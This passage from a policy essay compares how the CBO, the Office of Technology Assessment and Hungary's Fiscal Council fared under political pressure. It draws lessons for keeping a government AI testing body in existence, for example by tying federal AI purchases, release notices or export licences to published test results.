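Better numbers do not seem to explain why the CBO lasted. In *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, Krause and Douglas (2006) compared the CBO's fiscal projections with those of OMB, the president's budget office, and OMB's record before and after the CBO arrived in 1975. They concluded that the CBO had not improved the quality of American fiscal analysis. The two agencies shared information and produced work of similar quality, and OMB's projections often became worse after the CBO arrived.

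The decline in OMB's forecast accuracy is weak evidence against the CBO, because oil shocks and high inflation made the economy harder to predict in the 1970s. The two agencies' similar accuracy matters more, because if lawmakers could have got equally good forecasts from OMB, they must have valued the CBO for something else, such as having a number the president didn't control.

*Serving Competing Principals* (Engstrom and Kernell, 1999) examined whether OMB's and the CBO's estimates served their political masters. It measured the inflation-adjusted gap between OMB's estimates of the president's budget and the CBO's re-estimates from 1978 to 1999, regardless of which figure was higher. If both agencies were neutral, the gap should not depend on which party controlled Congress. The paper tested this with a regression that controlled for the size of the economy.

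The gap depended on party control. When the president's opponents held both chambers, the two deficit estimates were about $24 billion further apart than when one party held the presidency and both chambers. The spending estimates were about $20 billion further apart, but the gap between the revenue estimates did not reliably differ. The largest gap in the deficit estimates, $73 billion before adjusting for inflation, came in 1990, when a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress.

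The result is fragile because it rests on so few years. Based on the published standard error, the 95 percent interval for the $24 billion figure runs from less than $1 billion to about $48 billion. Party control and the size of the economy together explained less than a tenth of the variation in the gap. The paper also lists 1995 as a year of both unified and divided government, which is probably a mistake but matters in a sample of 22.

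Even if the pattern is real, the study can't show which agency shifted its numbers. OMB is an obvious suspect because, according to the study, David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, later boasted of having fudged its figures. But the explanation could also be innocent, since a president who expects Congress to reject his budget may fill it with proposals whose costs are hard to estimate.

Two findings in the study are useful for designing a testing body. When each party held one chamber, the gap was not reliably wider than under unified government. Engstrom and Kernell suggest that having to serve both parties may have limited the pressure on the CBO. They also found no partisan pattern in the agencies' baselines, which assume policy stays unchanged and so give analysts less room for judgement. An AI test with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, like a baseline, leaves less room for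 judgement than a forecast of the harm a model might do, which resembles an estimate of a president's untried proposals.

Independence from the president also left the CBO exposed to pressure from Congress. In June 1998 House Republicans threatened to cut the office's funding unless it raised its revenue estimates. Their own party had chosen its director, June O'Neill. Speaker Newt Gingrich wrote to the House Appropriations Committee that if the CBO did not fix the problem, "we must review the structure and funding for the CBO". His complaint had some basis, because revenue kept exceeding the forecasts. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained that year that the CBO was starting to look like an arm of the Republican Party.

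Agencies that work for the president also do not always produce the forecasts he wants. From 1979 to 2003, the Social Security Administration's long-term economic forecasts were less optimistic than OMB's, though both agencies were in the executive branch. Formal independence gave Congress a second opinion, but neither study suggests that it guaranteed a better or more neutral one.

### A similar office with stronger rules

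OTA opened in early 1974, a year before the CBO. Congress created it to study the likely effects of new technologies, partly because members were tired of relying on the executive branch for technical advice. By the late 1980s the two offices had nearly equal budgets and much the same design.

| | CBO | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Congress | Congress |
| Overseers | The two Budget Committees, led by the majority party | A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party |
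| Director | Chosen by congressional leaders for four years | Chosen by the board for up to six years |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Outside experts | Two standing panels | A separate panel for most studies |
| Usual speed | Before the floor vote | 18 to 24 months for a full study |
| Role in procedure | Scores nearly every bill a committee approves | None |

OTA had stronger formal protections against partisanship than CBO. The minority party held half the seats on its board, which could issue subpoenas but apparently never did. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, OTA consulted about 2,000 outside experts a year and required a committee's senior minority member to agree to each study the chairman requested. Its reports listed policy options without choosing one, and a leading congressman complained that he needed "clear strategic advice" instead.

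OTA's leaders were slower than Rivlin to keep politics out of hiring. In the early years, several board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 a Republican quit the board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made it a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to monopolise the agency.

Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor who took over as director soon afterwards, ended this patronage. A senator threatened to halve OTA's budget if he went ahead, and Peterson recalled answering that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. He stayed less than a year and a half, and John Gibbons then ran the office for 14 years. By 1991, researchers from one conservative and one centrist think tank reported that both parties considered OTA highly credible. OTA's early trouble supports Joyce's point about founding leadership, but the office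 had largely recovered long before Congress closed it.

Congress also used OTA's work. OTA reported in 1983 that screening employees with lie detectors had no scientific basis, and a 1988 law strictly limited the practice. In 1994, the year before it lost its funding, OTA reviewed a plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers for the Social Security Administration. The New Atlantis reports that Congress then drew on OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars, enough to fund the office for more than a decade.

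### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. By March 1995, Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the legislative branch, had said he intended to end OTA's funding. OTA then had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995).

The office had Republican defenders too. Representative Amo Houghton proposed an amendment to move OTA into the Library of Congress, with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money. The House narrowly agreed, according to Sternberg's report at the time, *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*. (A later Congressional Research Service history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, states that the amendment failed, but also quotes a Senate report saying the House had adopted it.) The Senate Appropriations Committee objected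 that the move would harm the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library. The final law provided only enough money to close OTA, which shut at the end of September, though Congress never repealed the law that created it.

Opponents publicly gave two main reasons for closing OTA. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said OTA did "a good job" but duplicated work by other agencies. That was at best partly true, because no other agency covered the same range of technical subjects in the same depth. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that reports arrived after Congress had made its decisions. He had a point, though OTA also gave briefings and interim reports, and many of its subjects came before Congress repeatedly.

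Some Republicans also thought OTA favoured Democrats. In April 1984 it published a paper on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. A physicist working under contract wrote the paper without the usual expert panel, and concluded that the chance of success was too remote to be a basis for national policy. Two later OTA reports were more thorough but also pessimistic. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the agency's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Resentment over missile defence may well have led some members to vote against OTA, but few admitted it publicly, so the number is unknown.

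Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who also wrote a book about OTA, argues in *The Death of an Agency* (1998) that the Republicans chose to close OTA because it was tiny, little known and had no constituency. They wanted to look serious about cutting government, but powerful interests protected the larger agencies. By closing OTA they could claim to have abolished an entire agency, and almost nobody would complain.

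Blair (2013) adds in *Closing OTA* that OTA's work was not fully part of any established congressional process. Only committee leaders and the board could request studies, so the office served few ordinary members. Many of the Republicans elected in 1994 had hardly heard of it. The House had not formally appointed its half of the board for the new Congress, so the office lacked half its official protectors during its worst crisis.

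Gibbons, by then President Clinton's science adviser, described the problem to Leary (1995) in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) suggests that OTA might have survived if it had been less neutral and won the support of one party. That seems doubtful, because the Democrats were the party most likely to support it and had just lost both chambers, and because the CBO survived the same year without taking sides.

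The timing is the strongest evidence for Bimber and Blair's argument. In late 1995, a few weeks after OTA closed, the same Republican majority insisted that Clinton balance the budget using the CBO's estimates. Republicans had complained about both offices, but they needed the CBO for their main fight with the president.

Congress eventually missed some of OTA's work. In 2001, six years after OTA closed, it asked GAO, its auditing agency, to try a single technology assessment, and GAO had completed 16 by 2019. The delay in arranging even one trial suggests that few of Congress's regular decisions had depended on OTA.

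### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary tried something closer to the CBO. A 2008 law created a Fiscal Council to analyse the budget and estimate the cost of bills. It had three members, led by the economist George Kopits, and several dozen analysts. The first members received nine-year terms in February 2009, more than twice as long as a CBO director's, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*. But the council could only advise, and a Socialist-led parliament had appointed its members.

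In April 2010 Viktor Orban's Fidesz party and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. On 8 November the Fiscal Council criticised the new government's draft budget for not showing in enough detail how officials had derived the main figures (MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010)). This was a fairly mild finding, since the council still expected the deficit to fall.

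The next month parliament changed the law. The original council lost its staff and budget, and a new three-member board, including the heads of the central bank and the state audit office, took over. Kopits resigned effective February 2011, citing an "evident cessation of trust", according to AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns*. *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), a post on the British economist's blog Mainly Macro, described the council as "effectively abolished".

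The government's supporters disagreed. László Domokos, the head of the state audit office, wrote of the council's "strengthened mandates" (Domokos, in *Credibility and Flexibility*). He was formally right, because Hungary's new constitution required the council's consent before parliament could pass a budget. But Domokos sat on the new board himself, and the council lost its own analysts just as it gained this power. Without them, it could not produce an independent estimate and would struggle to know when to refuse consent.

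The close timing suggests that the criticism angered the government, but it doesn't prove that the criticism caused the change, because Fidesz was replacing many of the institutions it had inherited. The council had also worked for less than two years, which was too short for members of parliament to depend on its estimates. Even if some had, those outside the governing alliance didn't have enough votes to save it. A majority would need both chambers and usually the president's signature to do the same to the CBO.

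### What three cases can show

Three cases are too few to show why one institution lasted and another did not. The CBO and OTA differed in speed, subject, publicity and procedural role, and any of these could have mattered. Hungary has a different constitution and had a much stronger majority. All three cases are also unusually well known, so they may not be typical. A fair test would need to compare many advisory offices, including ones that closed with so little notice that nobody studied them.

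The comparison is more useful for showing what does not guarantee survival than what does. OTA belonged to Congress, made no policy recommendations, used outside experts and had a good reputation with both parties, but Congress still closed it. Members of Hungary's council had long fixed terms, and the council had a legal duty to estimate costs, but these protections did not save it either. All of these features may still help an office produce honest work, and may even be necessary.

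The Congressional Research Service survived 1995 even though no bill has to wait for one of its reports, so OTA's lack of a formal role in procedure doesn't fully explain why it closed. CRS answers questions from every member of Congress, and closing it would have annoyed hundreds of offices within days. CRS and the CBO both suggest that an office is safer when many people with power use its work often and would quickly notice if it stopped.

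Even this explanation may partly reverse cause and effect. Congress might have given the CBO a central role because its early estimates were good, which would return the credit to Rivlin. Either way, a new office needs to do good work and have regular users.

### Who would complain if the test results stopped

When CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, several lawmakers wrote letters, but there were no reports that this delayed a purchase or a model release. Designers of a testing body should therefore look for a decision that officials make often and that requires a published test result. Three candidates are government purchases of AI, release notices from developers, and export licences.

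| Decision | Who would complain if results stopped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | Agencies waiting to buy, sellers waiting for contracts, losing bidders | Covers only models offered to the government |
| Release notices | Developers, but only if they had to wait for the result | Would need a new law |
| Export licences | Exporters and the officials who decide | Results could stay secret |

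Federal purchasing looks like the best place to start. Suppose the law barred agencies from signing a contract for an AI model unless the testing body had published a report on that version. An agency wants to buy a coding assistant for 20,000 employees, and two companies bid. If the White House stopped the reports, the agency could not sign. Its managers and both companies would complain, and so would, probably, the members of Congress from districts where the companies employ people. They would want the reports back even if none of them cared about AI safety.

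Purchases would also create a need for published results, whereas a private briefing would be enough for many other decisions. A losing bidder can already protest a federal contract to GAO, and would want to see the winning model's scores. Waivers are the weak point, because officials in a hurry will ask for them, and if they can get them quietly, they will stop needing the reports. The law should require the head of the agency to sign and publish each waiver.

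Release notices would cover more models, including those that the government never buys. But a developer will press the government to keep the testers working only if it must wait for their report before releasing a model. If it may release the model anyway after, say, 30 days, it has no reason to complain about a late report and may prefer not to get one. President Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary, so it creates no such pressure.

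Using test results in export licensing would put the testers close to an important decision. The American testing body is already part of the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of advanced chips. But a decision about a chip depends mainly on the chip and the buyer, so officials would need test results only if the government also licensed exports of the models themselves. Officials could also read the results in private, in which case exporters would insist that testing continue, but not that the public see the findings.

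Any of these arrangements would require the testers to work quickly, because an agency will not wait 18 months for a report on a model that its developer will have replaced by then. The testing body would need a short standard test with a deadline of a few weeks, and could publish longer studies separately. It should also answer simple questions from any member of Congress, so that newly elected members have a reason to know it exists.

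People who depend on a result also have a reason to influence it. House Republicans used the CBO's estimates against Clinton in 1995, and less than three years later they threatened the CBO's budget over its revenue forecasts. A company waiting for a contract would want a quick and flattering report, and so might the agency that had already chosen the company's model. The testing body would be safer if it also served people who wanted a strict test, such as rival bidders and the security officials who would have to deal with a breach.
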